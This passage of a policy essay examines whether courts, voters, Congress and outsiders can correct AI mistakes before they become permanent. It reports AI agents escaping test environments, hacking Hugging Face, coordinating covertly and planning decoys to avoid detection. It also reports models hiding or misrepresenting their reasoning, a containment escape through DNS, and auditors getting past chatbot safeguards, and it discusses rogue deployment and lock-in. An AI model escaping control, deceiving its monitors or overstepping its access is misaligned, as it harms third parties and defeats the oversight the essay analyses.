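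California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, calling the company a public nuisance. A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the community's health or safety. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and links the suit to cybersecurity incidents. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the state also accuses the company of deceptive claims about safety. Lawyers have used public nuisance claims against polluters and opioid makers, but applying them to experiments inside an AI company is new.

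These cases are encouraging for anyone who wants checks that fail independently. Florida's attorney general is a Republican and California's is a Democrat, neither works for the president, and each can sue without a legislative vote. Most of their claims rest on general consumer protection or nuisance law, which the FRONTIER Act would leave in place. The California suit is more relevant to dangerous models because it challenges a company's conduct before it sells anything.

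So far, however, they are only accusations, and lawsuits are slow. Mississippi sued the tobacco industry in 1994, and 46 states reached a settlement worth more than $200 billion in 1998, after Congress had failed to pass its own that year. The states corrected a problem that Congress had not, but they did so 34 years after the surgeon general reported that smoking causes lung cancer.

### What voters did in November 2026

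Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, according to Associated Press figures in Franzen (2026), *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. The party won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932. The next morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives.

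Few people voted mainly about AI. Hashim thinks AI decided some local races and ballot measures but not the election, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, agrees that it was rarely the main issue. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly attributes the Democrats' victory to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. The technology journalist Casey Newton listed high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption as the main causes, and anger at the administration's embrace of the AI industry as one of the others. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises his argument, calls the result a mandate to rein in AI. That overstates the result, because votes cast over high prices don't show what voters want senators to do about model testing.

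Data centres were a more local issue for voters. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers". Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity.

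Opposition to data centres shows that people can correct something they dislike, but the problems they corrected were mostly noise, land use and electricity bills. Refusing a data centre does not make AI models safer, and Newton points out that companies can build elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra found that American voters reward disaster relief more than preparedness, so it is unsurprising that they acted first on the most visible part of AI.

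### Money on both sides

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the result through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan cites a tracker that counted $79 million of spending in 68 congressional races. Most of the money came from two rival networks.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
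| Aim | Light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Major backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, with $1 million from Dario Amodei personally |
| Spending for or against Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million for |

Bores, who helped write New York's RAISE Act, finished second in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network gained much from its spending. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal records to put the two networks' spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent in all the primaries. Anthropic gave money to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that the nonprofit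 not spend it on elections.

After that the networks largely avoided contested general election races, which Sledge found had received only 5 percent of their direct spending. Leading the Future did spend $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future had started with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

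Hashim says the safety PACs "won big", but most Republicans backed by either camp lost, and a donor who backs Democrats in a Democratic landslide will look successful whatever the issue. The result still matters for Congress, because legislators are less likely to fear a network that lost the competitive general election race on which it spent the most, and the industry had spent its money partly to create that fear. It is less reassuring that Anthropic, which has its own commercial interests, helped to finance the safety PACs.

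### What the new Congress can do about a veto

The new Congress meets in January 2027, and President Trump can veto its bills. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even on Hashim's high projections, the Democrats would be 11 votes short in the Senate and 29 short in the House. An ordinary bill also needs 60 senators to end debate, so the Democrats would have to win over four Republicans to send a bill to the president.

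Congress rarely overrides a veto. Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode him once, on the annual defence bill. Legislators who want AI rules could attach them to a bill like that, which presidents find hard to veto. House Republicans tried the same method in 2025 to block AI rules.

Congress also has powers that do not require the president's signature. Either house can investigate and issue subpoenas, and Senator Ed Markey has suggested that Democrats would issue a great many. A Senate majority can refuse to confirm nominees, and both houses can bargain over spending. Congress could use these powers to expose a great deal about AI companies and agencies, but it cannot use them to make a developer test a model.

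Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong bill in the first few months of 2027, requiring testing and government approval for the most powerful models. He thinks President Trump might sign it, because Trump hates losing and may blame the advisers who tied him to the industry. Londono (2026), by contrast, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that only light regulation will survive a presidential veto, and welcomes that. Investors seem to have expected some change. Smith reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the election, though fear of data centre bans could account for much of it.

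### The distance between opinion and law

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, but federal law hardly reflects that view. Congress has shown that it can act on a narrow harm. In 2025 it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it 409–2. The main federal step on the most capable models in the first half of 2026 was an executive order that set up voluntary reviews.

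Congress has had plenty of AI proposals to act on. Members had introduced dozens of bills by September, according to Bullis (2026), *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. That month, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

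The most drastic proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both houses pass it first. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. By November, Casar was calling a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

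The bill's failure is weak evidence that legislators are ignoring voters. People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to ban it, and can care more about rent than about AI. Legislators are supposed to weigh how strongly people feel, and until recently most voters did not feel strongly about AI. The absence of a much milder law is harder to excuse. Altman himself asked senators in May 2023 to license the most powerful models, and more than three years later Congress has not required companies to publish a safety plan.

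Newton fears a repeat of social media. Politicians argued about it for years after the 2016 election, but Congress never passed meaningful regulation and left the job mainly to judges and juries. AI policy has moved further in some respects, since three state legislatures have passed safety bills and both parties have lost interest in defending the industry unconditionally. If Hashim is right about early 2027, voters will get a federal law about four years after the first prominent warnings. I would count that as slow correction, though rather quick compared with Michigan's nine years.

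If he is wrong, voters will have to wait until November 2028 to replace the president, and a successor would take office in January 2029. Until then, the state laws would remain the main binding rules on AI safety, unless Democrats had agreed to override them to get the president's signature on a federal law. The president has wanted federal preemption since 2025, and a weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws would leave the country with fewer ways to fix its mistakes than it has now.

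## Whether outsiders can learn what AI companies and agencies are doing

Voters and legislators can correct only the mistakes they hear about. Studies of newspapers in India and the United States found that coverage changes what politicians do. But while a reporter can observe a flood directly, hardly any outsiders can examine an AI model that its developer has not released, and few of them would know how to tell what was wrong with it.

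### What hides AI from outsiders

Companies use their strongest models internally before they sell them. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An internal model has no customers to complain if it misbehaves, so only employees are likely to notice.

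Officials classify many military uses of AI, which creates the outer layer of the "double black box". Even suppliers may know little about these uses. Anthropic, for example, could not access its own models once the Defense Department was running them. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that nearly a thousand employees urged the two companies to resist the military's demands for fewer restrictions. The employees could object to the proposed terms because Anthropic's dispute had made them public, but they would have much more trouble finding out how soldiers used the models afterwards.

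Civilian agencies are easier to watch because a 2022 law requires them to publish a list of their AI uses every year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that 11 agencies listed 1,110 uses in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. FedScoop reported that the Small Business Administration did not publish its list until March 2026. The lists also reveal little about whether the systems work. If Michigan's unemployment office had published one, it might have described MiDAS as software that detects fraud without mentioning that most of the software's accusations were false.

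Even experts with full access are losing one of their best ways to understand a model. Developers look for misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. OpenAI disclosed a milder form of this problem when it released GPT-6 Astra in September and described it as "less monitorable" than earlier models.

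### The victim noticed first

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of its AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information that would help with the task. They coordinated on a message board that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. An unreleased research model was the main driver of the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

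OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had called the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

OpenAI then invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at its offices. They focused on the agents' activity from July 7 to 13, according to METR's summary, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They published their findings in late August, five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, whereas Michigan's agency took far longer to admit that its software was at fault.

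The investigation missed nearly 20,000 posts that other researchers found on an abandoned German website. The posts were by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had been communicating there for weeks. Senator Richard Blumenthal described the discovery in a September 9 letter to Sam Altman and asked whether OpenAI had withheld information from METR and Redwood, and why it had given them data on only one week (Blumenthal 2026). He noted the researchers' suggestion that OpenAI had known about the website by June, and asked when it had learned that its agents might have used other sites too. Representative Greg Casar and other members of Congress complained in a separate letter, published by Casar's office, that OpenAI had not released its logs.

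Outsiders learned a great deal, but partly by luck. The agents left messages that anyone could read, and they attacked a company whose staff could recognise a break-in. If they had spent the same weeks corrupting OpenAI's own safety research, no outside victim would have called the FBI.

METR had also warned of something similar. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its conclusion that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without people knowing. This is impressive evidence that outsiders can understand advanced AI if companies give them access. But METR could not make anyone act on its warning. It also sees only what a company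 agrees to show it, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can subpoena an airline's records.

Blumenthal and Casar could not compel answers either, because their party does not take control of Congress until January.

### What insiders and auditors revealed

The most alarming information of the year came from anonymous employees. On November 24, Mills reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources described the debates and said the models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

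Two dozen sources are a lot for one article, and neither company denied the central claim in its reply. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if that hurt the company. But Mills could not give readers the test results, so outside experts cannot judge whether the employees are right. People who worry about a model are also more likely to talk to a reporter than people who do not.

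The employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would stop criminals from using them, but faults would be harder to detect without millions of customers using the models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

AI workers have also spoken openly. On July 28, 1,134 of them published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and by the next day it had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signers asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. Legislators therefore learned, without anyone leaking a secret, that many of the people building AI want a way to slow it down. But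 the letter is poor evidence that employees can safely criticise their employers, because Dario Amodei signed it and OpenAI supported its aims in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Government auditors found weaknesses in chatbots' safeguards without needing an insider. In spring 2026, GAO staff covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help someone plan an attack. All four did, each in less than 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a second report with that title, released in November 2026. The safeguards reacted every time, but the testers got around them with common techniques. They then checked with experts that the plans were feasible. The chatbots had assembled existing information in hours instead of weeks or months.

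GAO answers to Congress, not the president, and did not need the companies' permission to test their chatbots, so its test is the kind of independent check that Madison's admirers hope for. But GAO labeled the chatbots Platforms A to D in its published table, so customers cannot tell which one gave which answers. The method also works only on products that auditors can sign up for, so it would have revealed nothing about the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

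### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The week OpenAI ended a pause in training its most capable models, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three safety staff. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

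OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini there had been a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

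Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter on October 8, they denied telling *The Information*, a technology news site, about their concerns over monitoring Astra. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or restricting outside auditors.

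Nobody outside the company can tell who is right. OpenAI has good reasons to guard its secrets, since a thief could use them to build a dangerous model. Even an honest researcher might have been careless with them. But an engineer who does not know what Korbak did wrong may decide it is safest to tell METR as little as possible. The dismissals could therefore discourage candour even if OpenAI was justified.

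Later events were somewhat reassuring. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, to work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they do not give evaluators the same access as employees, which Altman had promised. Mills also found her two dozen sources less than eight weeks after the dismissals. Fear had not stopped employees from talking to her, although it may explain why they spoke anonymously.

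### What whistleblower law covers

In 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter urging AI companies not to retaliate against people who publicly disclose risks after other methods have failed (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

California's SB 53 gives some AI company employees limited whistleblower protection. Since January 2026, developers of the most powerful models may not punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. They also may not use confidentiality agreements to prevent such reports. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. The largest developers must also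 let employees report anonymously within the company, and must tell those who report each month what has been done about their concerns.

The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not protect an engineer who discovers a danger while making a model faster, and it would not protect a contractor. An older California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but much of what frightens AI researchers is legal.

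SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, not to a newspaper or METR. Korbak's job probably qualified him for protection, but his conversations with METR would not count as protected reports. A worry that a new model is harder to monitor might not qualify as a specific and substantial danger either, at least until the model had done something.

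The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors throughout the industry who tell Congress or a regulator about a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law. It would not protect those who go to the press. Workers who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

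A separate whistleblower law covers government employees, but President Trump has replaced many of the officials they would turn to, including inspectors general and a member of the board that hears their appeals. An official who finds a fault in a classified AI system can legally tell only people authorised to know about it.

### Suing to stop development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a judge to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

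The nonprofits will probably struggle to get such a broad order. To sue under California's unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges, and most people have not lost either to an unreleased model. The state's supreme court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it ruled that staff time diverted to fighting a practice can count as a loss. A judge might still decide that legislators should settle whether to halt an industry.

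But the suit could help outsiders learn what the companies are doing even if the plaintiffs lose. If it survives the companies' early attempts to have it dismissed, the nonprofits can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Minnesota's suit against tobacco companies in the 1990s uncovered millions of pages of documents, and its 1998 settlement required the companies to keep them open to the public. AI companies would surely ask the judge to seal their documents as trade secrets, and some of those requests would be justified. The plaintiffs could not share what they learned from the sealed documents.

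### When agents do the work

Leaks depend on employees seeing something worth leaking. Suppose 100 people at a company can see evidence of a serious problem, and each has a 1 percent chance of disclosing it. The chance that at least one of them will is about 63 percent. If fear halves each person's willingness, that chance drops to 39 percent. If AI agents take over the work and only 20 people still see the evidence, it drops to 18 percent, even if those people are as willing to disclose it as before. With both changes, it is about 10 percent. Automation could therefore reduce leaks more than a dismissal that frightens employees, even if no company intended it to.

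Agents leave better records than people. A company can log every message an agent sends and every file it opens, so investigators would not have to rely on anyone's memory. METR learned what it did about the Hugging Face attack largely because the agents had discussed it in writing. But the company owns the logs and decides how long to keep them, and if Mills's sources are right, the reasoning recorded in them is becoming less trustworthy.

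An AI agent could also report wrongdoing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report published in May 2025, describes tests in which users appeared to be doing something seriously wrong. When testers gave the model suitable tools and told it to take initiative, it sometimes locked users out of computer systems or emailed journalists and the police. Anthropic had not designed the model to do this, and warned users against giving it such instructions in ethically doubtful situations.

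Its caution was reasonable, because even a very accurate agent would raise many false alarms. Suppose agents complete ten million tasks a day and one task in a million involves a real crime. If the agents report 90 percent of the crimes and wrongly report one innocent task in 100,000, they will send about 9 true reports and 100 false ones a day. An official would have to investigate about a dozen people to find one offender. Someone could also forge documents to make an agent accuse a rival. A human employee can make the same mistakes, but usually knows the people involved and hesitates to make an accusation that could ruin them.

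Agents may not report each other either. According to Blumenthal, OpenAI's agents worried about getting caught and planned for some of them to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys. Developers might train agents to be more honest, but they could also train them to keep quiet. A company has an obvious reason to want agents that never email journalists, and an agency that handles secrets has an even stronger one. An employer that wants to dismiss a human whistleblower has to find a reason and may have to defend it in court. It can replace an AI whistleblower with the next version of the model, and no current law would make it explain why.

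## Whether correction can come before a mistake becomes permanent

A warning about a dangerous AI system is useful only if somebody still has time to act on it. A country corrects a mistake in time if:

detection time + decision time + enforcement time < window

Detection time runs from the start of the mistake until someone able to raise the alarm knows what is wrong and what caused it. Decision time runs from then until a court, legislature, company or other body with authority decides to change course. Enforcement time runs from that decision until the people responsible carry it out. The window runs from the start of the mistake until nobody can undo the harm, so a mistake that stays hidden for a year uses up a year of the window.

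A country can still correct a mistake that has permanently harmed some people. Families who lost their homes because of Michigan's fraud software may never get them back, but the state switched the software off after about two years. Correcting a mistake before it becomes permanent matters most when the mistake could end a country's ability to change course.

### Which AI mistakes leave little time

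Losing control of an AI system could leave the least time for correction. A company can shut down a model on its own computers, but if the model has copied itself to machines elsewhere, nobody may be able to find every copy. A one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

A seizure of power might take hours or days. South Korean legislators voted down martial law about three hours after the president declared it, and they could not have done so if soldiers had cleared the chamber first.

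Surveillance removes the chance of correction more gradually. An agency that uses AI to read everyone's messages can identify the organisers of a protest before they hold it. The longer the surveillance continues, the fewer people dare to campaign against it, so a programme that Congress could easily have ended in its first year might be nearly impossible to end by its fifth.

There is much more time to correct bad rules for chatbots, because a company can change how a model behaves for every user within a day. Correction comes too late for parents whose child has died, but the country can still fix the rule. Job losses also leave governments years to retrain or support people, unless unemployment deprives workers of the economic leverage they would need to demand that help.

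### How long past corrections took

| Mistake | Start | Main correction | Time taken | What the correction did not repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | September 1960: a company applies to sell the drug in the United States | March 1962: the company withdraws its application | 18 months | At least 17 American children were born with deformities |
| Sedition Act | July 1798: it becomes law | March 1801: it expires | 2 years 8 months | Editors had already served prison terms |
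| Internment of Japanese Americans | February 1942: President Roosevelt authorises it | December 1944: the army announces that it will let people return | 2 years 10 months | Families had lost homes and farms, and Congress waited until 1988 to compensate survivors |
| McCarthyism | February 1950: Senator Joseph McCarthy says communists work in the State Department | December 1954: the Senate condemns him | 4 years 10 months | People had lost careers, and some blacklists continued |
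| Leaded petrol | February 1923: it goes on sale | January 1996: a ban for road vehicles takes effect | 73 years | Lead had damaged the brains of several generations of children |

Thalidomide, a sedative that harmed unborn children, was the quickest case because the law let officials act before the drug went on sale. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the company for better evidence of safety. West Germans had been able to buy the drug since 1957, and thousands of their children were born with deformities. The American cases came mostly from samples the company had given to doctors or from pills bought abroad. Congress tightened the drug laws in October 1962, less than three months after *The Washington Post* told Kelsey's story. The press and Congress acted quickly, but the rule requiring approval before sale had already prevented most of the harm.

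The government interned Japanese Americans openly, so detecting the internment took no time. Mitsuye Endo challenged her detention in July 1942, but the Supreme Court did not rule in her favour until December 1944. On the same day, it upheld the order that had excluded Japanese Americans from the West Coast. With leaded petrol, too, deciding what to do took much longer than detecting the danger. Refinery workers died of lead poisoning in 1924, less than two years after sales began, but a committee appointed by the surgeon general found no good grounds for a ban.

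The Sedition Act is the most encouraging case, because the mistake was corrected even though the law attacked the checks themselves. It made false and malicious criticism of the president or Congress a crime, but not criticism of the vice president, Thomas Jefferson, who led the opposition. Prosecutors went after opposition editors before the 1800 election. Jefferson won anyway and pardoned the people convicted. But the government had few prosecutors, and other editors kept printing. An AI system that found every offending article would have made it harder for them to continue.

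The choice of cases could easily mislead. The table leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed or corrected, which makes correction look faster than it is. It also leaves out the many small errors that officials fixed within a week and historians forgot, which makes correction look slower. An average of the five times would therefore mean little. The dates are also debatable. Counting McCarthyism from 1947, when President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees, adds almost three years. Counting leaded petrol from 1970, when Congress strengthened federal power over fuel additives, cuts its time from 73 years to about 25.

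Lead additives were much the same chemicals in 1970 as in 1923, so the country had decades to debate them. But an AI system may be far more capable by the time a court rules on it.

### The pace of AI

METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. In 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would grow about 24-fold in the 32 months that the Sedition Act was in force. Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that METR has since found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI does more of the work. If the doubling time also halved, task length would grow more than 500-fold over 32 months. These trends may not last, and being able to do longer tasks is not the same as being more dangerous.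 But legislators writing rules for today's models should expect those rules to apply to very different models.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. The amount of code is a crude measure of progress, since some of it may be unnecessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and called for companies to slow down so that work on the risks could keep up.

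Congress has rarely acted within months, even after an obvious disaster. It passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on corporate accounting about eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and regulators then had to write the detailed rules. Amodei also describes political institutions as slow, comparing them to Treebeard, a slow-speaking character in *The Lord of the Rings*.

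### OpenAI's two pauses

Companies can move much faster. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates this pause to late July, though OpenAI did not announce it until August 18. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave another reason for caution, early evidence that its coming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own rules.

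OpenAI also tightened its security, but on September 20, 33 days after the announcement, another model escaped containment. While working on a search task without internet access, it found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

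This time OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days, until October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It abandoned the training run that had produced the escaped model and planned a new one. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI said in November that it could now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. If it had had that system in September, and the person who acknowledged the alert had ordered a halt at once, the model would have run for about 19 minutes. Detection and human reaction would have taken nearly all of that time, so stopping the job even faster would hardly help.

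The two and a half hours were long enough to copy a one-terabyte model over an ordinary fast connection. But the September model had only a narrow channel suited to short questions, and nobody has reported that it tried to copy itself. OpenAI therefore responded in time, but partly because of the goals this model happened to have and the channel it happened to find.

Both pauses came much faster than the corrections to the Sedition Act or leaded petrol. OpenAI could act within days because it needed nobody's agreement, but this also meant that no outsider could make it stop, confirm that the repair had worked or delay the restart. About three weeks after training resumed, the public learned of it from a statement covered in Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI was also slower with errors that hurt other people. One of its agents got around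 restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics website in June, and the authorities heard about it in September.

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. Condon also quotes President Trump saying that the United States will not be "putting on brakes". For now, then, the quickest available correction, a pause in training, depends on companies that lose money and time whenever they pause.

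### How a mistake could become permanent

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how artificial general intelligence could produce lock-in, a state of affairs that those living under it can no longer change. Past dictatorships ended because the ruler died, his successors wanted something else, his subjects rebelled or a foreign army defeated him. AI could remove most of these causes. Software does not age, and a government could store its goals in many places and compare the copies to repair errors. If later systems disagreed about what an instruction meant, they could restart the original system and ask it. AI soldiers and police with the same goals would have no reason to rebel. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution built this way could pursue the same goals for millions or even trillions of years, provided no outside power could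 destroy it.

They argue only that this is possible. It requires developers who can reliably give AI the goals they intend and a government with no rival strong enough to overthrow it. The United States in 2026 has neither. A much weaker form would still be disastrous, because a government that nobody could remove for fifty years would last for the rest of most adults' lives.

Rose Hadshar doubts that checks built for human speed will carry over to AI, and she thinks power could become entrenched without a coup. Journalists, judges and civil servants need time to understand what a powerful organisation is doing, and an organisation with millions of fast AI workers could move on before they finish. She told Qureshi that wars, unemployment and other emergencies would also compete for their attention. In *Extreme power concentration*, she adds that very rapid progress could leave elections too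 far apart to have much influence.

Hadshar illustrates this with an invented scenario in which an American company automates AI research in 2029. The government merges the country's AI projects under a secret council, and by 2035 executives from two companies steer its important decisions. Three federal elections in the meantime should give voters enough chances to correct this, but almost nobody realises what has happened because the companies' systems supply most of the news, forecasts and advice. The problem here is detection more than speed, so slowing AI down by a year would not necessarily help. The scenario also assumes that rival companies, foreign governments and the executives' own staff all fail to expose them. She acknowledges factors that make such an outcome less likely, including that coups almost never happen in mature democracies and that AI could make governments more transparent.

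### The case that there is enough time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view that institutions cannot keep up with AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and adopting those products. Invention can be quick while adoption is slow, because people have to change their habits, organisations have to rearrange their work, and mistakes in places like hospitals can do serious harm. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around steam engines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people staying in control and many employed to supervise it.

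If they are right, there is plenty of time to correct most mistakes before they become permanent. A hospital that adopts a bad diagnostic program can drop it before other hospitals copy it, and courts and legislators can learn from early failures. Drastic measures to slow AI would then delay useful products for little gain in safety.

Much of the evidence from 2026 supports them. The federal government has adopted AI more slowly than private companies, and most workers still have their jobs. Software is the large exception, and it suits rapid adoption because programmers can easily test code and undo a bad change.

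Because AI is built out of software, companies can use a new model to develop the next one without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any customer had bought the model mainly responsible. According to TechSpot, Anthropic's agents also escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. Slow adoption gives institutions time to deal with the effects of products, but not with an accident inside a laboratory.

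Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that these accidents had ordinary causes and ordinary remedies. OpenAI had left a gap in its network controls, and it responded by cutting off internet access during training. Nobody has shown that the damage was permanent. But OpenAI's first repair failed within five weeks, and the next model may be better at finding gaps. Their argument is persuasive for job losses, biased hiring software and bad medical advice, but much less persuasive for loss of control.

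### Buying time

*Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called on AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. In September, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was considering a voluntary pause with rival companies, though *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted that competitors might find it hard to agree. Companies that agree to slow down also risk accusations of restricting competition, and TechSpot reports that the calls for a slowdown had already helped trigger an antitrust suit.

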